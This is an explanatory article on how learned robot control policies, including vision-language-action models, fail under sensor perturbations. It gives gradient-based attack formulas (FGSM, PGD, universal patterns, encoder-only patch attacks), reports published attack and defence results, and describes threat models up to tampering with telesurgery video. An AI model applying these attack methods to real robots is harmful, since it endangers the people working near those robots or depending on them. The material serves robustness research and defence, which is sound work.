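# Robustness of learned robot control policies to sensor perturbations, and what input filters can do about it

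## What is a learned robot control policy, and how can its sensor input go wrong?

A learned robot control policy is a function that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next action or actions. Training on data determines this function, whereas a traditional industrial robot follows waypoints and equations that an engineer wrote. The function is nearly always a neural network. Its inputs are typically camera images and proprioception (measurements of the robot's own body, such as joint angles). Many recent systems also take a written instruction. A policy that takes in camera images and outputs motion commands is called a visuomotor policy.

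A learned robot control policy acts on whatever readings it receives from the sensors, whether or not they are correct. A perturbation is any difference between the reading the policy receives and the correct reading, which is what a clean, properly mounted sensor would give in an undisturbed scene. Many perturbations have no effect on the robot's work, but some that are too faint for a person to notice make it fail at nearly every attempt. One old precaution that needs little computation is a filter, which processes the readings before they reach the policy.

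### One control cycle

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cube off a table. A camera records an image of, say, 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. A visual encoder, the part of the network that handles images, turns them into a list of features, which are numbers that reflect shapes, textures and positions more than raw brightness. The rest of the network combines the features with the joint angles and computes an action, perhaps "move the gripper one centimetre down and keep it open". Motor controllers carry out the action. The camera then records a new image with the gripper in its new position, and the cycle repeats.

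Developers of large policies usually start with an encoder already trained on huge collections of captioned images, then freeze it or retrain it only lightly to keep what it has learned. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), who describe this practice in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, also call the encoder the main entrance for adversarial image perturbations. If the encoder is public and frozen, an attacker can download an exact copy of it.

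A robot control policy operates in a closed loop, in which each action changes what the sensors report next. One error can therefore put the robot in a worse position for the next step, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph is no worse off for the next. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* how a wrong observation leads to a wrong action, which changes the robot's position and viewpoint and therefore its next observation. The loop can also help, since a robot that drifts slightly to the left may detect this in the next image and correct it. Whether the loop worsens or corrects an error depends on the task and on whether the perturbation is still present when the next image arrives.

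### Kinds of policy

The usual names for types of learned policy overlap, because some refer to how the policy was trained and others to how it produces an action or what the network contains.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, often given by a person steering the arm by remote control. The simplest version minimises the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions. In *How vulnerable is my policy?*, Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) note that with this version, errors compound during a run and the policy copes badly with tasks that have several good solutions. If half the demonstrators passed a cup on the left and half on the right, the average of their actions would steer the arm into the cup.

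Diffusion policies are a form of behaviour cloning that avoids the averaging. The policy starts with random numbers in place of an action and uses the current observation to remove the noise over many steps, until a usable action remains. Different random starts can lead to different good solutions. The output is usually a chunk, a sequence of future actions, which the robot executes in whole or in part before it processes another image. Li and colleagues call this interval a blind spot, because new images cannot correct the movement until it ends. But when Patil and colleagues added a fixed perturbation to the images, their diffusion policy held up better the more actions it executed per image. They suspect that this is because the perturbed images enter the control loop less often. Very long chunks, however, make the robot react late.

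Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. The policy tries actions, usually in simulation. A programmed reward function scores the outcomes, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to refine policies first trained by behavior cloning.

A world-model agent keeps a learned internal state of its surroundings and predicts how that state will change, so it can compare the predicted outcomes of several actions before choosing one. A bad sensor reading can affect the current action and also corrupt the stored state, which can affect later actions even after the sensor has recovered. DYNA-2 is a current commercial example. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced it in August as a "World-Action Model" that learned to predict both the next video frame and the next action from over a million hours of first-person human video. The performance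 figures in that announcement are the company's own.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies built on a pretrained vision-language model. They take images and a written instruction as input and output robot actions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the term to Google's RT-2 of July 2023, which generated robot actions directly from a multimodal language model. Most VLAs learn their actions by behaviour cloning. Some output each action as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. Others use flow matching, a method related to diffusion. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) summarises the process as transforming Gaussian noise step by step into a chunk of future actions that fits the observation.

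Robustness research lags behind the release of new VLAs. Physical Intelligence released π0.5 with open weights in 2025, and Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* describes it as widely used, though no longer the company's most advanced VLA. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers through a hosted service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Google DeepMind followed in November with a new VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. Li and colleagues report that most published attacks and defences for VLAs use OpenVLA, a 2024 open model with seven billion parameters, and a result on OpenVLA need not hold for a model two generations newer.

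### Noise, conditions and attacks

Perturbations come from three sources, and the differences between them decide what a filter can do.

Random sensor noise comes from the measuring device itself. In dim light, a camera chip records slightly different values for the same grey wall from one image to the next. In the simplest case, the errors average to zero and are independent across pixels and images.

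Changes in conditions are harder to remove. Evening light, a smear on the lens, motion blur or a camera knocked a few degrees to one side will change thousands of pixels together, and the change may last for minutes or for the rest of the robot's working life. Averaging successive images will not remove a smear. How well the policy performs under these changes depends mainly on whether its training data contained anything similar.

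In a deliberate attack, somebody chooses the perturbation to make the policy fail. The attacker may alter the digital image before it reaches the policy or place something in the scene, such as an adversarial patch, a visible pattern optimised to mislead. Liu and colleagues point out that the physical result can be identical to that of an accident, since a robot may overlook an obstacle because of either an ordinary perception error or a patch. The distinction still matters a great deal for testing, because only an attacker searches for the worst case.

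### Why average performance says little about the worst case

Suppose that one output of a policy is a weighted sum of its $n$ input values, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. A perturbation that adds $\eta_i$ to the $i$-th value changes the output by

$$w_1\eta_1 + w_2\eta_2 + \dots + w_n\eta_n .$$

Suppose every $\eta_i$ is either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, and every weight has the same size $m$. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. If someone picks each sign to match the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the change is $\varepsilon m n$. This is $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical random change, or about 388 times for the image of 150,528 values. Even a tenth of this worst-case change is about 39 standard deviations from the average of the random trials, so no feasible number of trials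 would produce a change that large.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the core of this argument for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Although a deep network is not a weighted sum, they argued that common networks behave almost linearly over small distances because designers build them that way to make training easy, so the many tiny changes still add up.

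Robot policies show the same gap. Patil and colleagues tested five kinds of behaviour cloning on a simulated cube-lifting task, once with random Gaussian noise and once with a single optimised pattern added to every image. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 96% of runs under noise and in none under the pattern made for it. The diffusion policy fell from 100% to zero, and two others also fell to zero. The fifth, which selects actions by scoring random candidates, fell from 80% to 64%. The noise was at least as large as the attack. Its standard deviation equalled the attack's limit per pixel value, so about a third of the noise values exceeded that limit before any clipping. On a harder task, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, plain behaviour cloning scored 0.60 under noise and 0.10 under its own pattern. Passing a noise test therefore does not show that a policy can withstand an optimised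 pattern.

### Norms and budgets

"Worst case" means nothing until somebody says which perturbations count. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation that a test allows, and a norm is the rule for measuring its size. Two norms dominate. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes:

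$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i|, \qquad \|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \dots + \eta_n^2}.$$

A common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range from 0 to 1. The budget thus lets every value rise or fall by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the range. Most people would not notice such a change in an ordinary scene.

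An L2 budget lets an attacker concentrate the perturbation in a few pixels. Changing all 150,528 values by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2. With an L2 budget of that size, an attacker could instead turn a square of seven by seven pixels from black to white and leave the rest of the image unchanged, which the L-infinity budget forbids. A value of $\varepsilon$ is therefore useless without its norm, as is a comparison of $\varepsilon$ between studies that used different norms.

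Neither norm measures changes in conditions well. If the camera shifts by one pixel, values along a sharp black-and-white edge change by the full range, about 32 times the budget of 8/255, yet the shift may not affect the robot. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L-infinity norm and left richer measures of visual similarity to later research.

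### How an attacker computes the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the sign-matching trick to a whole network in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image, and $\theta$ is the network's trained weights, which the attack does not change. The correct output $y$ is a label for a classifier, or a reference action, such as the demonstrator's, for a policy. The loss $L$ measures how far the network's output is from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss grows as that value increases, and "sign" keeps only whether that number is positive or negative. The attack then moves each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases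 the loss. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes a version for an L2 budget, which divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs.

One large step can overshoot, since the gradient describes the network only near the starting image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

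$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big).$$

The image after $k$ steps is $x^k$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any image outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. With a budget of 8/255, the projection clips each pixel value to within 8 levels of the original. In steps of two levels, a value of 100 reaches 108 after four steps and stays there if the fifth would take it to 110. To steer the robot towards a chosen action, the attacker replaces $y$ with that action and reverses the sign of the step.

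PGD often starts at a random point within the budget, which can be essential when attacking a policy. If the reference $y$ is the policy's own action on the clean image and $L$ is the squared difference, the gradient at the clean image is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better, which is why PGD became a standard test. However, their evidence came from classifiers of small images, and they conceded that isolated, far worse perturbations might exist. A policy that withstands PGD has therefore not been proved safe.

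Both formulas need the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the policy's weights and can compute the gradient directly. Patil and colleagues consider this realistic for robots because developers increasingly publish the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the perturbation on a similar model and uses it on the real target. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Some researchers count transfer attacks as black-box, and Liu and colleagues add a "gray-box" attacker with partial knowledge. Anyone can attempt a white-box attack on π0.5 because its weights are public. An outsider attacking a model behind a hosted service would have to use queries or a substitute model such as π0.5.

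### Why put a filter in front of the policy

Engineers filtered sensor signals long before robots used neural networks. A controller that responds to all the noise in its readings makes the robot's arm shake. Averaging a few readings reduces the shaking but adds some delay.

Filters also suit learned policies because they leave the policy unchanged. Retraining a network with billions of parameters is expensive, and a customer who rents a policy through a hosted service may have little say in how it was trained, but can still blur, average or compress each image before sending it. A simple filter also takes little computing time, which matters because, as Li and colleagues stress, a correct decision can be useless if it comes too late.

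Early research on attacks also included filters. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues listed feature squeezing, which coarsens an image to erase small perturbations, among the existing defences, but objected that it was unclear what such methods guaranteed. The simplest temporal filter, which averages several successive images, illustrates the difficulty. Averaging reduces independent noise because the errors partly cancel, but it does not weaken a pattern that is the same in every image, like the one that stopped Patil and colleagues' policies from lifting the cube.

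## Do robot policies inherit the weaknesses of image classifiers?

In most published tests, robot policies do inherit the weaknesses of image classifiers, although usually from a general-purpose visual encoder and seldom from an actual classifier. A policy contains the same kind of network as a classifier, so it may react just as strongly to many tiny, coordinated changes in the image. It may also contain the same pretrained encoder as a public vision model, in which case the same changes should disrupt both. Only a shared encoder would let an attacker prepare a perturbation on a downloaded network, without access to the policy.

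The rival explanation is that training on robot data creates its own weaknesses. If so, an attacker would need the finished policy or a close copy of it, and starting from a more robust encoder would help the robot's developers less.

### The linear argument

In the earlier example of a policy whose output is a weighted sum, an attacker who gives each input change the same sign as its weight changes the output by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For $n = 150{,}528$ input values, weights of size 0.001 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this change is about 4.7. Random signs typically change the output by about 0.012. On a motor command that runs from −1 to 1, the random pattern would be negligible, while the matched one could drive the command from one end of its range to the other. The same calculation applies to a steering angle and to a classifier's score for "cat", which is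 the simplest reason to expect the same weakness in a policy.

The arithmetic also explains how a perturbation made for one policy can harm another. Let the attacker match the signs of policy A's weights and add the resulting pattern to the images of policy B. If all weights have size $m$ and the signs of the two policies agree on a fraction $q$ of the values, B's output changes by

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n\,(2q-1).$$

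If two networks agree on half of the values, as they would by chance, the terms cancel. If they agree on 55%, the change is about 0.47, a tenth of the worst case and 39 times the typical random change. A perturbation designed for one network can therefore affect another that resembles it only modestly.

A policy that shares an encoder with an image classifier is likely to share some of its weaknesses. In the linear case, the encoder is a matrix $E$ that turns the image $x$ into features $Ex$, and the rest of the policy is a list of weights $v$ on those features. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by $v \cdot (E\eta)$. If $E$ magnifies $\eta$ strongly, every policy that uses $E$ receives badly distorted features. The damage still depends on $v$, because a policy is unaffected if it gives no weight to the distorted features, which might describe the wallpaper, for example. Retraining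 $E$ on robot data may also change which perturbations it magnifies. Real policies are not linear, so experiments are needed to show how often policies ignore the distorted features or retraining changes the encoder's sensitivity.

### From classifiers to cloned policies

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. The altered images often fooled networks with a different design or different training data. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues explained this weakness by the networks' near-linear behavior. In 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to reinforcement-learning policies that played Atari games from the screen image (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*). The policies' scores dropped sharply under perturbations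 that would not have bothered a human player.

For robot arms, the broadest comparison is the behaviour-cloning study by Patil and colleagues, whose cube-lifting results illustrated the gap between random noise and an optimised pattern. The revised version, which differs in title and scope, is *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025). It tested policies on three simulated tasks. In Lift, the arm picks up a small cube. In Can, it moves a soda can from a large bin to a small one. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod, which needs precise alignment. Each policy received 84 by 84 pixel images from a front camera and a wrist camera. The attack had an L-infinity budget of 16/256, about twice the usual 8/255, and did not change the joint measurements.

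The attack was a universal perturbation, meaning one fixed pattern for all images. It starts from a blank pattern $\delta$. In each round the attacker adds $\delta$ to the images in the demonstrations, computes the gradient of the policy's loss for every batch, and sums these gradients into a total $G$. The pattern then moves one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(G)\big).$$

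This attack runs projected gradient descent on the whole dataset instead of a single image. The attacker can do all the computation before the robot runs.

The table gives success rates before and after the white-box version of this attack, as percentages of 150 runs. LSTM-GMM is a cloned policy with a memory of past images. Implicit behaviour cloning scores random candidate actions and picks the best. VQ-BET chooses among a learned set of action codes.

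| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion policy | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
| VQ-BET | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

With a random pattern of the same budget, the diffusion policy still succeeded at least 96% of the time on all three tasks, so the drop in success came from optimising the pattern. The Lift figures for the diffusion policy and VQ-BET call for some caution because they varied by about 35 percentage points between random seeds, and in the first version of the study the diffusion policy's success on Lift had fallen to zero. The results for implicit behaviour cloning on Can and Square are uninformative because that policy could hardly do either task even without an attack.

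These results establish that cloned policies are fragile in the way classifiers are, but the transfer tests are more useful for finding out why. Kalra and colleagues first made patterns on one policy and applied them to a separately trained policy of the same type and architecture. If the architecture alone determined the sensitive directions, these patterns should work nearly as well as white-box patterns, which are made on the attacked policy itself. They did not on Lift, where the diffusion policy still succeeded in 97% of runs and plain behaviour cloning in 77%. However, the diffusion policy's success rate fell to zero on Can and 12% on Square.

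Transfer between different algorithms was just as uneven. Patterns made on the diffusion policy did the most damage to other policies. On Can, they cut the success rate of plain behaviour cloning to 1% and that of LSTM-GMM to 11%, compared with 72% and 83% under random patterns. In the other direction, no pattern made on another algorithm brought the diffusion policy below 87% on Square. On Lift, almost nothing transferred except to LSTM-GMM. Kalra and colleagues report a reduction of up to 88% on Lift, but they measure it from the unattacked policy's 95% success rate. A random pattern alone lowered LSTM-GMM to 41%, so the transferred pattern accounts only for the further fall to 11%.

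In the study's first version, Patil and colleagues also took patterns made on policies with the 18-layer image network ResNet-18 and applied them to policies with the 50-layer ResNet-50 on the Can task. Success fell from 88% to 30% for the diffusion policy and from 70% to 34% for plain behaviour cloning, but stayed at 70% for VQ-BET. Policies whose image networks differ in depth can therefore be sensitive to some of the same patterns.

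All five algorithms in the main comparison used the same ResNet-18 design, learned from demonstrations of the same tasks, and trained their encoders together with the rest of the policy. Kalra and colleagues do not identify the cause of the transfer, which could be similar features or similar behaviour. For example, if every policy must locate the can to grasp it, every policy fails when a pattern hides the can.

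### Attacks that use only the encoder

A more direct test is to optimise the perturbation using only the encoder's features. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) built such an attack, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack, in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. It needs the encoders' weights, but not the weights of the language model that processes their output or any knowledge of which robot the policy controls.

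The encoder of a VLA divides the image into small tiles and computes a list of features for each. Let $p_i$ be the features of tile $i$ in the clean image, $p'_i$ the features of the same tile when the patch is in view, and $w_j$ the features of the $j$-th word or word fragment in the instruction. The attack raises

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\big|,$$

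where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of tiles and words, and $\cos$ measures how far two lists of features point in the same direction. A high value means that the image no longer relates to the instruction as it did before, so that the tile with the bowl may stop matching the word "bowl". A further term, with four times the weight in the main experiments, pushes the features of each tile away from their clean values.

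Xu and colleagues tested the patches on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten manipulation tasks. The patches measured 50 by 50 pixels in images of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area. OpenVLA takes one camera image as input. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant, and Physical Intelligence's π0 also use a wrist camera, and each camera got its own patch. The table shows the average failure rate over the four groups.

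| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25% | 3% | 15% |
| Random patch | 47% | 14% | 19% |
| Patch made on the policy's own encoder | 100% | 65% | 46% |
| Patch made on the base model's encoder | 75% | 30% | 24% |

OpenVLA failed in every run, compared with about 97% of runs under two older attacks that compute gradients through the entire policy and use objectives written for its actions. Access to the rest of the policy therefore gave the attacker no advantage, at least on a model this vulnerable. Patches made on one group of LIBERO tasks did about as much harm on the other three, although they were somewhat weaker against OpenVLA-OFT.

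The last row of the table is the most relevant to inheritance. In that test, the attacker had access only to the base model, the general robot model that developers had fine-tuned to produce the version under attack. The patch kept about half of its advantage over a random patch against OpenVLA, but was only about as effective as a random patch against π0. Fine-tuning on a few dozen tasks had evidently changed many of the sensitive directions. The base model had itself been trained on robot data, so this experiment does not test the encoder as it was before any robot training.

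*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks World Action Models, which, like DYNA-2, learn to predict images and actions together. These policies process images through a public variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures into a compact code and reconstruct them. The attack uses six frames from a single task and adjusts one patch over 500 steps to change that code as much as possible. The optimisation uses no actions, rewards or policy outputs.

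The patch covered 6.5% of the input. Over 2,000 simulated runs on all 40 LIBERO tasks, it cut the success rate of the policy FastWAM from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch in the same place left it at 81.45%. With the same patch, unchanged, two versions of another policy, DreamWAM, succeeded in only 1.45% and 1.00% of runs. A patch made the same way for RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, cut FastWAM's success rate to zero and that of a third policy, Motus, from 87% to 11%. On a physical robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, success fell from 92% to zero for FastWAM and from 80% to 20% for DreamWAM.

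When Lu, Jiang and colleagues placed patches made on VLAs in front of FastWAM, its success rate was about 76%, only five percentage points lower than with a random patch. So the patches worked across policies with the same visual encoder but largely failed on a policy with a different one, even though the tasks were the same. We would expect this pattern if policies inherit weaknesses from their encoders, and similar behaviour on the task cannot easily explain it. However, the shared encoder was easy to attack even though it was never a classifier and its training involved no categories.

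A patch in one corner can disturb the features of the whole scene because the encoder contains an attention layer, which lets each part of the image draw information from every other part. Before this layer, less than 1% of the squared change in the features lay outside the area of the patch, and after it about 71% did. With a random patch, the figure stayed below 1%. Restoring the layer's clean attention weights while leaving the patch in place largely removed the disturbance elsewhere in the image. The patch also shifted the features in nearly the same way from scene to scene, which explains why six frames were enough.

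This transfer has limits. When the finished patch was moved to another corner of the image, FastWAM still succeeded in 93% to 95% of runs, about as often as with a random patch, though a new patch made for any given corner could be as destructive as the original. The effect also depended sharply on patch size. The policy succeeded in 66% of runs when the patch covered 3.35% of the input, but in fewer than 4% when it covered 3.96%.

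Even separately trained encoders can have a good deal in common. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, fitted a linear map from the visual features of one VLA to those of another and found that it explained about 65% of the variance. They then proved that if features $f_B$ of the target equal the mapped features of the attacker's model plus a remainder, a perturbation that moves the attacker's features by $\Delta f_A$ must move the target's by at least

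$$\|\Delta f_B\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}\,\|\Delta f_A\|_2 - \varepsilon_E .$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction, and $\varepsilon_E$ bounds how much the perturbation can change the remainder. The inequality is correct but may guarantee very little. According to the paper, the two models share only a low-dimensional part of their feature spaces, so $\sigma_{\min}$ can be close to zero. The 65% figure is a better argument than the bound, because agreement slightly better than chance was already enough in the linear example above.

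### What a hardened encoder recovers

If the weakness lies in the encoder, repairing the encoder should protect the policy. Xu and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA by retraining the visual encoder alone. They minimised

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|E(x) - E_0(x)\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\,\big\|E(x_{\text{patch}}) - E_0(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $E_0$ is the original encoder and $E$ the new one. The first half keeps the features of clean images as they were, so that the rest of the policy needs no retraining. The second half pulls the features of a patched image back to those of the clean one. New patches kept appearing during training, and every 1,000 steps the attack started again from a random patch so that the encoder would not simply memorise one pattern.

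The average failure rate under the embedding attack fell from 100% to 66%, while the failure rate without a patch rose by less than two points, to 27%. The hardening therefore prevented about half of the failures the attack had caused. Random patches became almost harmless. Failure rates varied widely by task group, with 39% on the group that tests spatial relations and 91% on the long tasks. The two attacks that use the whole policy also became less effective, although the encoder had not been trained on their patches. Their failure rates fell from 97% each to 78% and 61%.

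In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further and transferred robustness between policies for different tasks. They adversarially trained policies for several source tasks and recorded how this changed each encoder's weights. They then averaged the changes, rescaled the average according to the size of the original changes, and added it to the encoder of a policy for a different task. The target policy received no adversarial training of its own. In trials with a physical robot and printed patches, average success rose from 20.3% to 45.8%. This improvement on a different task suggests that the encoders share a weakness.

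It does not show that the fault came from pretraining. Every image perturbation, whatever its origin, passes through the encoder, so an encoder that gave an attacked image the same features as the clean one would stop them all. Robot training could also have produced the same fault in every policy.

Xu and colleagues suspect something similar, that the encoders overfit to the appearance of the robot arm, because robot datasets are small and the arm fills a large part of nearly every image from a fixed camera. The patches from their attack looked like parts of a robot arm, as did those from older attacks on OpenVLA. Overfitting would also explain why π0 held up best, since it saw wrist-camera images from the start of its robot training, while OpenVLA-OFT saw them only during fine-tuning. But these models differ in many other ways, so the ranking is weak evidence for this explanation.

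*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) provides better support. In one experiment, it penalizes an existing patch attack for disturbing the features of the image tiles that show the robot. The attack remained strong under a small penalty, but as the penalty grew, it weakened until it was about as harmful as a patch of random noise. Much of the damage evidently comes from misleading the policy about its own arm. A useful control would apply the same penalty to an equal number of background tiles, since any restriction makes an attacker's task harder. If the result holds, a policy can inherit an encoder that is easy to disturb, but robot training determines which disturbances matter.

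### What robots do not inherit

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so an attacker only needs to push the input across a decision boundary. Most policies output continuous actions, whose errors vary in size. A gripper that closes two millimetres off centre will still lift a cube but may miss the rod when placing a square nut. This is probably why the diffusion policy succeeded 47% of the time on Lift but only 1% on Square under the same perturbation budget. A policy's vulnerability therefore depends partly on the task. OpenVLA outputs tokens, much as a classifier outputs labels, but the tokens represent numbers, so its errors also vary in size. One of the older attacks exploits this by steering the policy towards the token furthest from the correct one.

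Attacks also need a different loss for each type of policy. For plain behaviour cloning the attacker maximises the squared error of the action, much as for a classifier. A diffusion policy has no single output to differentiate, so Kalra and colleagues attack one denoising step at a time. They add known noise $z$ to a demonstrated action, let the network predict that noise from the perturbed image, and maximise

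$$\big\|z - \hat z_\theta(s+\delta,\, a^k,\, k)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $s$ is the clean image, $a^k$ is the noisy action at denoising step $k$ and $\hat z_\theta$ is the prediction. Chen, Xue and Chen had already shown in *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) that diffusion policies are open to attack through their denoising process. Randomness in the choice of action is thus no protection by itself.

For implicit behaviour cloning, the attacker tries to worsen the score of the demonstrator's action. Kalra and colleagues credit the policy's random sampling for its small drop on Lift, from 76% to 69%. The drop may instead be small because the attack targets only that action. The policy compares many candidates, so worsening the score of one good action does no harm if a neighbouring action is nearly as good. A better-designed attack might do much more damage, so the result depends on this particular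 attack as much as on the policy.

A classifier also has no equivalent of action chunks, the series of actions a policy executes from one image. Longer chunks made the diffusion policy of Patil and colleagues less fragile, but their protection is limited. The standard configuration already executed eight actions per image, and the white-box pattern still defeated it almost completely on the Can and Square tasks.

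The largest difference is feedback. Consider an arm whose distance from its target at step $t$ is $x_t$. The camera misjudges the distance by a constant $b$, so the policy sees $x_t + b$ and applies a correction in proportion to it:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t - k\,(x_t + b).$$

The number $a$ describes what happens without a correction. With $a = 1$ the arm stays where it is, and with $a > 1$ it drifts away, like a pole that somebody balances on a fingertip. The number $k$ is the strength of the correction. As long as $a-k$ lies between −1 and 1, the arm settles at

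$$x_\infty = \frac{-k\,b}{1-a+k}.$$

For $a=1$ and $k=0.2$, the final offset has size $b$, so the arm is off by exactly as much as the camera. For $a=1.1$ and $k=0.12$, the same sensing error produces a final offset of size $6b$. The second arm also takes longer to reach its final offset. It is off by only about $1.1b$ after ten steps, so a short test would miss most of the problem. Once the camera error is gone, the first arm loses a fifth of its remaining offset at every step, while the second loses only a fiftieth.

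Errors that vary at random from step to step do much less harm. If the camera's error is independent at each step and has a standard deviation of $b$, the arm's position has a standard deviation of about $0.33b$ in the stable case and $0.60b$ in the unstable one. A constant error is therefore three times as harmful as a random one in the stable case and ten times as harmful in the unstable one. As in the linear argument, but with time steps in place of pixels, errors with the same sign add up, and a universal pattern can produce such errors.

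Lu, Jiang and colleagues found that a policy's commands recovered quickly once they removed the patch, but the physical consequences remained. The encoder's position estimate is correct again, but the robot has already knocked the object over, and the policy's training demonstrations may not include any that start from that state.

### How far the claim holds

The evidence that robot policies inherit the weaknesses of image classifiers is strongest when developers use a public encoder unchanged. An attacker with such an encoder and a handful of images stopped several different policies on dozens of tasks. The evidence is weaker for encoders that developers retrain on robot data, where patches from π0's base model became less effective. For small policies that learn their encoder together with the rest of the policy, the evidence supports only a general resemblance to classifiers, since on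 the easiest task a pattern did not transfer reliably between two copies of the same design. How much a disturbed encoder harms the robot's performance depends on the rest of the policy, the task and the feedback loop, and a robustness score from image classification does not measure any of these.

A cleaner answer would require an experiment that varies pretraining and robot training separately. Researchers could train the same policy on the same demonstrations with four encoders: one pretrained as a classifier, one pretrained on captioned images, one pretrained to reconstruct images, and one with random initial weights. They would train one policy with each pretrained encoder frozen and another with it learning, while the random encoder would always have to learn. They would then optimise patterns on each encoder as it was before robot training and test them on every finished policy, with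 random patterns of the same size for comparison.

If policies inherited their weaknesses from pretrained encoders, a pattern made on one encoder would work on the policies that started from that encoder and on few others. If patterns made before robot training failed, but patterns made on a finished policy worked on policies with unrelated encoders, the robot data or the task would be the more likely source. Policies that started from random weights are a further check, because they have no pretrained weaknesses to inherit. If they were as fragile as the rest, replacing the encoder would only change which pattern an attacker needs.

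## What can an attacker do to a robot's sensors?

An attacker can make a robot fail by perturbing its sensor readings. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Published threat models can be roughly ordered by what the attacker must control: the pixels of every frame, one fixed pattern added to all frames, a printed patch, a textured object, the lighting, or the sensor hardware.

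Attacks later in this list require less access to the robot's computer but give the attacker less precise control over the image. An attack that requires little access may still require knowledge of the policy. For example, leaving a bottle on a table takes no technical skill, but designing the bottle's texture may require the policy's weights.

### Pixels on the way to the policy

To change pixels directly, an attacker has to alter the video between the camera and the policy. On many robots this would mean breaking into the onboard computer, where the attacker could perhaps command the motors instead. Remote surgery is a more plausible setting because the video crosses a network. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, point out that operators are moving from leased private lines to commercial 5G and fibre, and that earlier researchers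 intercepted a surgeon's commands through an unauthenticated protocol. Surgeons do not yet use learned policies in the clinic, so this is a future risk.

The study used a da Vinci research robot and artificial tissue. In the debridement task, the gripper picks a piece of foam off a soft surface and drops it into a container. In the suturing task, it pushes a needle through a raised wound. The three policies were a diffusion policy, π0 and ACT (a cloned policy that outputs chunks of actions). The attacker knows the policy's weights and changes only the camera image, so the joint readings stay correct. The table gives successes in ten physical trials, first for debridement and then for suturing, when the attacker's only goal was to make the task fail.

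| Change to the images | ACT | Diffusion policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 6 | 9, 7 | 7, 5 |
| Faint random noise | 9, 5 | 8, 7 | 6, 5 |
| One fixed pattern | 6, 1 | 5, 3 | 0, 2 |
| New pattern for each frame | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
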